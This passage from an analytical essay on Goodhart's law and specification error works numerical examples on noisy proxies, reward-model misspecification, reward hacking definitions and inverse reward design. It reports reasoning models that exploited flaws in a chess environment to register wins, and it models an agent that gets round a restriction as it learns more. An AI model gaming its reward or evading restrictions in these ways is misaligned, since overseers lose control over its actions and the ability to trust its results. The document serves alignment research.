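El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model but ask whether T and V still correlate among the top-scoring options. They call the effect weak when further optimizing the measure does not help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, change the definitions. "Strong" requires V to fall to its minimum, "weak" requires only that V stay below its maximum, and "benign" covers cases where the correlation disappears but V keeps rising. The last column of the table applies these later definitions to the earlier cases.

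| True value and noise | Average V as the threshold rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal V, normal noise | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded V, exponential noise | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded V, power-law noise | Rises, then falls to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Power-law V, noise with a lighter power law | Keeps rising | None | None |

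In the third row, T and V become negatively correlated among the top scorers, although the noise is independent of V. Options with lower V need more noise to reach the threshold, and when the noise follows a power law, options that need more noise tend to exceed the threshold by more. Suppose the density of the noise falls as 1/x⁴. Noise that exceeds a high level L then does so by L/2 on average. With a threshold of 10, an accepted option with V = 0 needed noise of at least 10 and has an average score of 15. One with V = 1 needed noise of at least 9 and has an average score of 14.5.

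El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that if the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ, picking a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. I would not use this as a general rule, because it comes from cases like the third row. In their own example with a power-law V and heavier power-law noise, the limit would be about the top 1 in 256, but the harm begins only at about 1 in four million.

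In their numerical results for lognormal noise, the average V rises, falls, and then rises to a new high. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Theorem 5 covers this case, so even if the second rise is real, the average V must eventually fall back to the unselected average.

"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. Noise that is independent of V, whatever its shape, can remove the whole benefit of selection, but it can't make the winner worse on average than a random pick. Raising an option's V without changing its noise never lowers its chance of passing a threshold or coming top, so better options are at least as likely to win as worse ones.

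### When a lower score is the better bet

In this variation on the example with 100 options, T is known exactly and the noise follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its variance is still 1. The table shows the correct posterior mean of V for several scores.

| Score T | Expected V with normal noise | Expected V with heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
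| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

A designer who knew only the variances would estimate each option's value by halving its score. Her estimate would be almost exactly right for a score of 3. For a score of 10, she would forecast 5, but such an option is worth 0.42 on average. She would also prefer it to an option scoring 3, which is worth more than three times as much.

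The designer might never notice this with a short list. The best of 100 scores exceeds 6 about 11% of the time, but the best of 1,000 does so about 68% of the time. With normal noise, the winner's true value averages 1.1 for 10 options, 1.8 for 100 and 2.3 for 1,000. With the heavy-tailed noise, it averages roughly 1.1, 1.3 and 0.7, so the designer would do better to search 100 options than 1,000.

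If she knew the distribution of the noise, she could rank the options by the right-hand column instead. She would choose one with a score near 3, and a longer list would only help her. With heavy-tailed noise, the normal formula and the advice to take the highest score both fail, but Bayes' rule still works.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out which kinds of noise cause the reversal when V is bounded. The posterior mean rises with the score for every prior exactly when the noise density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The simplest case has only two possible true values, 0 and 1. If p is the noise density, Bayes' rule gives

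log odds that V = 1, given T = t: prior log odds + log p(t − 1) − log p(t)

A good option needs noise of t − 1 to score t, and a bad one needs t. With normal noise of variance 1, the log-likelihood ratio between them is t − ½, so a higher score is always stronger evidence that the option is good. With Laplace noise, which is exponential in both directions, the ratio is constant once t passes 1, and higher scores provide no further evidence. With Student's t noise, the log-likelihood ratio shrinks towards zero as t grows, and the odds return to the prior. This is why the best performers in Denrell and colleagues' simulated industry were so likely to be unskilled.

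Gui and colleagues also simulated choosing the highest scorer from up to 512 candidates, with six different correlations between score and value. When the noise had a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, the winner's average value rose and then fell at every correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, the average was still rising at 512 candidates, although their theory implies that it would eventually fall. Good results from a search so far are therefore weak evidence that a much larger search would also go well.

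Statisticians came across this behaviour long before it was discussed under Goodhart's name. Bruno de Finetti wrote about a Bayesian approach to rejecting outliers, and A. P. Dawid published a paper on posterior expectations for large observations in 1973. Meeden and Isaacson (1977), in *Approximate Behavior of the Posterior Distribution for a Large Observation*, studied data from exponential families, which include the normal distribution with known variance but not Student's t. They found that the posterior after a very large observation is approximately normal around its mode. When someone estimates a quantity from many readings, it is useful if one extreme reading hardly changes the answer, but picking the highest of many scores favours extreme readings.

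### How heavy are the tails in practice?

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two reward models, which are trained on judgements by people or other AI systems to score an AI system's outputs. Each model scored 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and one also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, though one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The results suggest light-tailed noise but don't prove it, because the researchers observed T rather than N, and sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores.

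In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this method avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when the probability of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition allows some heavy-tailed rewards but not power laws. This doesn't conflict with Theorem 5, because the result limits n, whereas Theorem 5 lets selection pressure grow without limit.

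Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. For three of these models, the highest-scoring of the 32 programs was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than one picked at random. Independent noise can't make selection worse than chance, however heavy its tails, so those models must have given higher scores to incorrect programs because of something about the programs themselves.

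## Specification error: an objective that is wrong in a systematic way

The reward models that favoured incorrect programs would probably favour them again in a fresh batch. This is specification error, a gap between the formal objective T and the true value V that depends on the option's features.

Suppose an agent knows T perfectly and chooses an option. A gap between T and V for that option is specification error if somebody who knew the option's features but not its score could have predicted it. The agent's perfect knowledge of T rules out estimation noise, and the gap's predictability rules out proxy noise. In the hiring example, C's nine extra points from the coaching course are such a gap, because they remain however many exams C sits.

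Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply a similar thought experiment to machine learning. Trained models fall short of their objectives because of finite data, limited model capacity and imperfect optimization. Without these three problems, a model would satisfy its objective exactly, but the objective would still differ from what the developer wanted, because the objective has to be an explicit function, while human preferences are vague and depend on context. Maier and colleagues call this mismatch inevitable. That is plausible for an aim as broad as satisfying human preferences, but a developer who wants a list in alphabetical order can specify that exactly.

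### Four ways to get an objective wrong

The simplest mistake is to leave out something the designer values. Suppose the exam tests bookkeeping, but the owner also wants someone who is patient with customers. If patience is unrelated to bookkeeping skill among the applicants, she will get a good bookkeeper of average patience, which is only a missed opportunity. The omission does more harm when applicants with higher marks tend to be less patient, for example because those with the best marks spent years on practice papers and never dealt with a customer.

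A designer can also extrapolate a relation beyond the data. A gardener tries fertilizer doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units and finds that they add 0, 9.5, 18 and 25.5 kilos to his harvest. He adopts the formula that each unit adds 8.5 kilos, which is accurate to within one kilo for the doses he tried. The true gain from a dose d is 10d − d²/2. If he maximizes his formula over doses up to 20, he will use 20 units, expect 170 extra kilos and get none. The best dose is 10, which would add 50 kilos.

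In a change of regime, the relation is different outside the observed range. A wind turbine produces more electricity in stronger wind until the operator has to shut it down to protect it, say at 25 metres per second. A firm whose records stop at 20 could predict output perfectly up to that speed and still pick a site with steady winds of 30, where the turbine would produce nothing. More precise measurements might have shown the gardener that his line was a curve, but they would not help the firm, because its records contain no sign of the shutdown.

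The fourth possibility is that someone can raise the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which does not help them learn.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the gardener's mistake is "model insufficiency" and the turbine's shutdown is a change in regime, both forms of extremal Goodhart. The altered grades are "metric manipulation", a form of causal Goodhart. Another causal form is intervening on a shared cause of the measure and the goal. If a teacher drills general test-taking skills, students do better on two different tests, but their scores on the two are likely to be less correlated than before. The coaching course is closest to what they call a cobra effect, in which an incentive leads other people to find a different way of raising the metric. Their scheme has no separate category for an omitted attribute.

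A recruiter who only ranks existing applicants can encounter the extremal form but can't produce the causal one, because ranking applicants doesn't change them. An agent that builds or modifies its options can produce both.

### Omitted attributes under limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when omitting attributes from an objective leads to serious harm. In their model, a person values all L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the objective towards the highest level it can reach.

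Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. Otherwise the robot could lower one of these attributes a little, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned one, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The objective T is the sum of the first two attributes. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (invented figures), so that V is 16. As the system shifts attention evenly from the last two attributes to the first two, V rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. T rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

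At the end T equals V, because the omitted attributes contribute nothing. The designer is therefore not disappointed, although the chosen state is worth 5.9 less than the best state. The test at the start of the section would miss this error if she looked only at the chosen state. She would also have to check the alternatives, which T underrates by the value of the diversity and well-being they contain.

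The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. Its condition is that, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every incomplete objective and every attribute it omits, there is a floor on that attribute low enough that the robot will eventually push true value down to u or below.

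A two-attribute example shows what the condition excludes. Suppose a + b can be at most zero, both attributes start at zero, and the robot's objective is a alone. If true value is a + b, the robot does no harm, because each unit it takes from b adds the same value to a. If true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), each further unit of b the robot removes lowers true value by more than the last, and each further unit of a raises it by less. True value falls from −2 at the start to about −20 when a is 3 and b is −3, and to about −148 when a is 5 and b is −5. It can keep falling without limit unless b has a lower limit.

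Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this kind are enough, if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use and the resources needed for an extra unit never approach zero. The theorem covers any method that keeps optimizing, but it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. In the recommender example, V improved at first. It never fell below 14.1, because under a constraint on squares the system gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero.

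### Hackable objectives

An objective can omit something the owner values without ever scoring a worse outcome above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the objective counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a set of rooms above one the owner prefers, though it sometimes scores the two equally. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned.

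Their general definition uses policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under two reward functions, the pair is hackable when there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If one is the designer's true reward and the other is her proxy, switching from one of these policies to the other would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

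This standard is very demanding. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can use any policy, including randomized ones, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Suppose the robot's objective counts only the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time scores 0.5 on average but is worth 1.5. The objective was safe when the robot could only choose fixed sets of rooms, but it becomes hackable when the robot can randomize, because switching from the second policy to the first raises the score and lowers the value to the owner.

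The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never rank two points in opposite orders within a region that has volume, they must increase in exactly the same direction.

Skalse and colleagues concluded that, with a finite list of policies, a designer can always find a proxy that is neither hackable nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes between them must either agree with the true reward or reverse it.

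Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a policy with a low proxy score and a high true reward as just as worrying as one with a high proxy score and a low true reward, although an agent that maximizes the proxy would rarely find the first kind. They also stress that a hackable objective won't necessarily lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, optimizing deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. The definition also doesn't distinguish specification error from proxy noise, since a lucky applicant can outrank a better one just as a coached applicant can.

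### A correlation of 0.995

Designers often judge a measure by how well it correlates with what they want. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 computer programs whose true values, V, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An automated test gives each program a score, T, which equals V for every program except one. That program has a true value of −4 but overwrites its own test result with a 6.

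The correlation between T and V across all 10,000 programs is about 0.995. The highest correct score averages about 3.85, so an agent that maximizes T will almost certainly pick the exception. The designer's disappointment is 10 and her loss is about 7.85. She would have done better on average by picking a program at random, which has an expected value of zero. Shrinking every score by the same factor would still leave the exception with the highest score.

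The correlation is high because it averages over all the programs, but the outcome depends only on the one the agent picks. Weaker selection would usually miss the exception. If the agent tests a random sample of 100 programs and picks the one that scores highest, the true value of its pick averages 2.4. The average is 2.7 for a sample of 500, 2.5 for 1,000 and −0.2 for 5,000. A designer who had only tried samples of up to 500 would have seen the average rise with sample size.

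*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but the policy that maximizes average speed does worse than normal driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

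The test above is also hackable in this sense if the base policy is to pick a program at random, even though the correlation is 0.995. Independent noise in the proxy can't have this effect on average.

### A bounded normal distribution

One bad option among 10,000 may look contrived, but optimization can also become harmful without any exceptional option. Garrabrant's example is a joint normal distribution in which T and V have a positive correlation, but only points inside a circle around the origin are possible:

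T² + V² < n

An agent draws k points at random and picks the one with the highest T. With enough draws it will find a point close to T = √n, where V has to be close to zero. (Garrabrant writes this point as n, but the radius of the circle is √n.)

The table shows approximate averages for a correlation of 0.8 and n = 9. With these values, the circle excludes less than 3% of the original distribution.

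| Points drawn | Average T of the winner | Average V of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

V rises with T until T reaches about 2. Beyond that, the circle increasingly limits V, which can't exceed 0.77 when T is 2.9. Without the circle, V would average 0.8 times T however high T went, so more searching would always help.

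The circle could represent a limit on applicants' time. An applicant with nearly the highest possible mark must have done nothing but study for the exam, so an owner who knew about the limit could predict that the exam overrates such people. This overrating is therefore a specification error, although a check on a few hundred ordinary applicants would find a strong correlation and almost nobody near the limit.

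Unlike the faulty program test, this objective isn't hackable in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*. As the number of draws grows, V falls to zero, the same as for a random pick, so the designer loses all that moderate selection had gained, but no more.

### Learned rewards with a spurious part

Developers often train language models with a reward model's scores as the reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such a reward compresses many criteria into one number and so can't distinguish all the answers that people would. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. Features that were associated with approval, such as length or a deferential tone, can also raise the score without improving the answer.

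Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, represents this with a simple formula. The learned reward r is a weighted average of the answer's true acceptability q and a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here r is the formal objective T and q is the true value V, so the gap between them is (1 − α)(s − q). The reward overrates answers whose spurious score exceeds their acceptability and underrates the others.

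In Gans's example, α is 0.6 and a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. (His main text calls it a two-point example.)

| Answer | Probability before training | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, acceptability averages 0.743 and its correlation with the reward is about 0.88. Training makes high-reward answers more likely, but a penalty with weight λ discourages large changes from the original probabilities, so a smaller λ means more selection pressure. As λ approaches zero, the language model gives only the third answer, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

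The same reward is useful at intermediate settings of λ. Average acceptability rises to about 0.86 when λ is 0.04, because the first answer replaces the second, and the third is still rare. It falls to 0.78 when λ is 0.01 and to 0.55 when λ is 0.005, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

The result also depends on a small difference in rewards, 0.64 against 0.62. If α were above 8/13 (about 0.615), the first answer would have the highest reward, and maximal selection pressure would produce the best possible outcome. A developer would struggle to distinguish an α of 0.60 from one of 0.63 by looking at ordinary answers, since the third answer makes up only 2% of them. Gans's example therefore shows that a mostly correct reward can fail completely under strong optimization, but it doesn't show how often real rewards fail this way.

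In a 2025 test, Bondarenko and colleagues told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. If T is a registered win and V is a win by legal play, this is the fourth kind of mistake, because the models raised T without playing better chess. The researchers set this objective in an instruction rather than in training, so the test doesn't show what in the models' training led to the behaviour.

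Maier and colleagues go further and argue that, for general-purpose AI, continued optimization will plausibly reach a point where it makes outcomes worse, and that developers can't locate this point in advance. They base this on the tail results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, and on the claim that the error in a broad objective can grow along many unconstrained dimensions and so probably has a heavy tail. The first part of their conclusion is less well supported than the second. Not knowing how heavy a tail is doesn't show that it is heavy, and the reward-model scores that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly looked light-tailed. But the examples above support the second part without any assumption about tails. The faulty program test, the circle and Gans's reward all have bounded errors, and in each case the results of moderate selection didn't show where the decline would begin.

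## Why shrinkage does not repair a misspecified objective

In the 100-option example, an agent that halves its estimates stops being disappointed. One might hope that the same scepticism would protect a designer whose objective is faulty, since an option that exploits a fault tends to have a suspiciously high score, and shrinkage discounts high scores. But the agent is sceptical about its own estimates, and the fault is in the thing it is estimating. The argument goes as follows:

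1. The agent's estimate U is an estimate of the formal objective T. When the agent shrinks U, it works out the expected value of T given its evidence.
2. How far it shrinks U depends on how much random error it thinks U contains as an estimate of T.
3. Specification error is a difference between T and the true value V. It is already part of T, so it adds nothing to the random error in U.
4. As the agent gathers evidence, its shrunken estimates approach T, specification error included, and it chooses the option with the highest T.

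A recruiter who allows for his own careless reading will estimate C's official mark more accurately. The nine points C gained from the coaching course are part of that mark, so a better estimate includes them more fully.

Uniform shrinkage also keeps the options in the same order, as it did in the 100-option example. Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified when it does not rank the outputs in the order the developers would. If T scores a worse option above a better one, half of T does too. In the example from Gans, the least acceptable of the three answers still comes first after a developer halves all the rewards.

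### One mis-scored option among a hundred

This example uses the same 100 options, whose true values have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, with T equal to V for each. It adds an option with a V of −4 and a T of 6, like the program that overwrote its test result. The agent estimates every T with independent normal noise of variance 1, then halves its estimates.

After shrinkage, the new option's estimate averages 3, while the highest estimate among the ordinary options averages 1.77. The new option therefore has the highest estimate in about 98 of 100 runs, exactly as often as without shrinkage.

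When this option wins, the agent predicts a T of about 3 and gets 6. The designer gets −4, about 6.5 less than the best option was worth on average (2.51). Someone who audited the agent's forecasts against T would conclude that they were too low.

The table shows what happens as the agent's estimates improve. In each row the agent shrinks by the right amount for the noise.

| Noise variance | Share of each estimate that the agent keeps | Chance that the mis-scored option wins | Average V of the agent's choice | Average V without the mis-scored option |
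|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 57% | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 98% | −3.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | over 99.99% | −4.0 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 1 | practically 100% | −4.0 | 2.5 |

Better estimates help the designer when T scores every option correctly, but they hurt her when the list includes the option that T scores too high. Noise in the worse estimates sometimes made that option look less good, which kept her from choosing it.

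Correcting the agent's prior does not change its choice. Under a normal prior with variance 1, a T of 6 is almost impossible. Suppose the agent learns that about one option in a hundred has a T of 6. An estimate of 6 then implies an expected T of 5.97 instead of 3. The agent still chooses the mis-scored option, but now forecasts its score accurately.

Shrinkage also can't bring the option's estimate down to its true value. It pulls the estimate towards the prior mean, which is zero here, but never past it. If the agent could also do nothing, for a value of zero, it would therefore prefer the mis-scored option whenever the option's estimate was positive, however much noise the agent allowed for.

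### Errors that depend on the true value

A single exception is easy to picture, but specification error can also run through the whole list of options. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case in which V and the error T − V are jointly normal but not independent. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. Among options that score above a high threshold t, the average V is then approximately

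[(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)] · t

The fraction is the regression slope of V on T, which is their covariance divided by the variance of T. When c is zero, it equals the usual shrinkage factor, a/(a + b).

Suppose that weaker applicants take more coaching, so that for each point an applicant is worse at the job, the exam overrates him by 1.5 points more on average. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so applicants with higher marks are worse at the job on average. An owner who knew both variances but assumed the error was independent of V would use a slope of 1/(1 + 4), or +0.2. For applicants who score 4 points above the mean, she would forecast a value 0.8 points above the mean, but their value is on average 1 point below it.

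She could detect this mistake from the marks alone, because independent errors of that size would give T a variance of 5, and its actual variance is 2. But if she knows only that V has a variance of 1 and T a variance of 2, and she assumes independence, she will infer a noise variance of 1 and halve every mark.

Halving would be correct if the error were independent noise with a variance of 1. T has the same distribution whether the error is independent noise or the coaching effect, and the best of 100 scores averages 3.55 in both cases. The winner's true value averages 1.77 with independent noise but −0.89 with the coaching effect, which is worse than a random pick. An agent that knew every T exactly still couldn't tell which case it was in.

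The lemma in Majka and El-Mhamdi's main text requires a > b, which excludes this example and every other case with a negative slope. The absolute value of c can't exceed √(ab), so a + c is positive whenever a > b. The slope formula holds without requiring a > b, and the version of the lemma in their appendix omits that condition.

In their second case, V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when V is smaller. As the threshold rises, the average V of the accepted options falls to zero, the lowest possible value, whereas with independent heavy-tailed noise it would return to 1.

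At high thresholds, the average V declines faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the density of the error falls as 1/x³, the average V at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.000001. This reverses the usual pattern, in which heavier tails do more harm. The result depends on how Majka and El-Mhamdi link the error to V, but it shows that a designer can't judge an objective by the tail of its error alone.

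### Caution that wears off

Shrinkage can look like a safeguard while the agent is still learning. Suppose an agent works under some restriction and could raise T slightly by getting round it. Before looking closely, the agent expects such a move to change T by −k on average, with variance τ². It then estimates the effect of this particular move as u, with a noise variance of σ². The posterior mean is

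−k + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)](u + k)

This is positive only when

u > kσ²/τ²

With k = 2 and both variances equal to 1, the agent acts only if it estimates a gain of more than 2. A designer who saw it turn down smaller gains might think it respected the restriction.

The threshold is proportional to the noise variance, so it shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. Suppose getting around the restriction would really raise T by 0.3 and the agent averages several independent estimates before it decides.

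| Estimates averaged | Estimated gain needed | Chance that the agent gets round the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 99.7% |

The prior and the objective are the same in every row. If T is right, the early caution only delays a small improvement. But if the restriction protects something that T omits, the designer loses that protection as the agent becomes better informed. Testing the agent when it was less informed would not have warned her.

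She could instead write a penalty of more than 0.3 into T. The penalty would last because the agent would learn about it along with the rest of T. But she would be repairing the objective rather than relying on shrinkage, and she would have to know that the restriction mattered and roughly how much.

### Calibrating scores against true value

So far the agent has learned only about T. Someone who can observe V for some of the options can correct systematic error too. Suppose the owner has records of the marks and later job performance of 100 people like the current applicants. She can estimate the slope of performance on marks with a standard error of about 0.07, which is small enough to distinguish a slope of −0.25 from one of +0.5. If the records also show who took the coaching course, she can estimate its effect and subtract it.

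This is still Bayesian inference, and it may involve shrinkage, but she calculates the expected value of V given T and the applicant's features, whereas the recruiter calculated the expected value of T given U. Bayes' rule can correct a specification error if the evidence concerns V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi say that in real-world settings we have access to neither the goal nor the discrepancy. That is too pessimistic for a firm that keeps records of its employees' work, but closer to the truth for an objective such as the long-term good of a community.

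Data about V also help only with the kinds of option they cover. Suppose the designer in the example with the mis-scored option checks 20 of the 101 options at random. She has about a 20% chance of including the mis-scored one. If she misses it, she finds that T and V agree perfectly on all 20, and she trusts T more.

Even a perfectly calibrated objective can lead to bad outcomes if it contains too little information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed objective over outcomes. One theorem covers objectives that score every outcome at its expected true value given the objective. The designer is then not disappointed on average, but the agent may still do much worse than one that acts at random.

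In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that only 1% of outcomes are safe, but 90% of possible policies lead to safe ones. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, will probably just fall over. A capable agent that maximizes an objective with no information about safety reaches an essentially arbitrary outcome, which is safe only 1% of the time, whereas a random policy leads to a safe outcome 90% of the time.

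Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information the objective must contain to do better. In the simplest case it is

(1/p) × D

where p is the chance that the agent can bring about any given outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the required chance of safety and the chance without any information. To raise the chance of safety from 1% to 50%, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 2.3 billion bits.

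The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and letting p be the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that p would still be tiny, because outcomes in the same group are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. This seems doubtful for broad groups. If a designer can describe a large class of safe outcomes that the agent can nearly always reach, p is close to one and the limit is only a few bits. The theorem shows that calibration isn't enough by itself, but the size of the limit depends heavily on how well the agent can generalize.

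### More doubt about unfamiliar options

An agent could also treat the scores of unfamiliar options as less reliable. In the example with the mis-scored option, suppose the agent assumes an error variance of 3 for that option and 1 for the others. It then keeps a quarter of that option's estimate instead of half, and chooses the option in about 25% of runs instead of 98%. If it assumes a variance of 9, it almost never chooses the option.

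The agent's estimate of T has a noise variance of only 1 for every option, so the extra variance must represent doubt about whether T matches V. This doubt helps only if it is greater where the real error is greater. If the agent assumed a variance of 9 for every option, their ranking would not change. Extra variance on an unfamiliar option would also make it lose when its true value was 6, because the agent could not distinguish it from the mis-scored one.

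*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies this idea in training by weakening updates where misspecification is likely to be large. This requires a good way to estimate where misspecification is large. The agent's uncertainty about T is unreliable for this purpose, because an agent can be very unsure how an ordinary option will score and completely sure how one that exploits a loophole will score.

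Even an agent that is correctly uncertain about its reward function may not act cautiously. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that maximizing expected reward over several possible reward functions is the same as maximizing their average. If an option is equally likely to be worth −10 or +12, its expected value is 1, and the agent prefers it to a certain 0.9.

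Some Bayesian methods even favour uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training in the example from Gans. One derivation treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r is optimal, where β is the weight of the penalty on large changes to the language model and the highest possible reward is zero. If r is uncertain, averaging these probabilities gives an effective reward of

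β log E[exp(r/β)]

With β = 1, suppose an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or −2. Its average reward is −1, but its effective reward is about −0.57, so it ranks above an answer whose reward is certainly −0.8. The exponential gives extra weight to higher possible rewards, so a developer who wants caution has to add it separately.

### Treating the objective as evidence

A more ambitious reply rejects the first premise of the argument, that the agent aims at the objective as written. In inverse reward design, the agent treats the written objective as evidence about what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers write objectives that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. In the notation used here, the probability that a designer with true value V writes the objective T is proportional to

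exp(β × average V of the behaviour that T produces in the training environment)

Here β measures how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing objectives. The agent combines β with a prior over possible true values and uses Bayes' rule to infer V.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, so she doesn't think about lava and gives it no penalty. If the robot later encounters lava and optimizes her objective as written, it may drive straight through.

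A robot that uses inverse reward design can reason that the training map contained no lava, so any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. It therefore learns nothing about how Alice feels about lava from her failure to penalize it. Suppose its prior gives equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 as the true reward for crossing a square of lava. Its posterior is the same, with an average of zero, so a robot that maximized expected reward would still take a shortcut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, so it treats lava as −10 and goes round it.

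They tested the method on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and the method also worked when the robot had to infer rewards from raw observations. The method did less well when Alice's reward relied on a classifier that could recognize only the three familiar types, because it could classify lava as the target.

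In another test, two sensors gave the same reading as each other on every square in training, but one of them could not distinguish lava from the target. A robot that took Alice's weights literally could head for the lava. Inverse reward design accounted for the fact that she could equally well have put the weight on the other sensor, so the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. Ordinary shrinkage would not have corrected this kind of specification error.

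Worst-case planning has its own drawbacks. The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The plan also depends on the baseline the robot compares its options with, because rewards have no natural zero. If a designer fixes one action's value at zero under every possible reward function, the robot chooses another action only if that action is better under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they set the zero at the robot's average behaviour in training. This worked partly because the test maps were similar to the training maps.

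They also acknowledge that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their model of the designer's mistakes is simple too, and they leave systematic biases for future work. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a related approach, training against a set of objectives sufficiently correlated with the true reward. This can protect the designer from many mistakes, but only if the true reward is that closely correlated with the objective she wrote.

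### When the agent has finished learning

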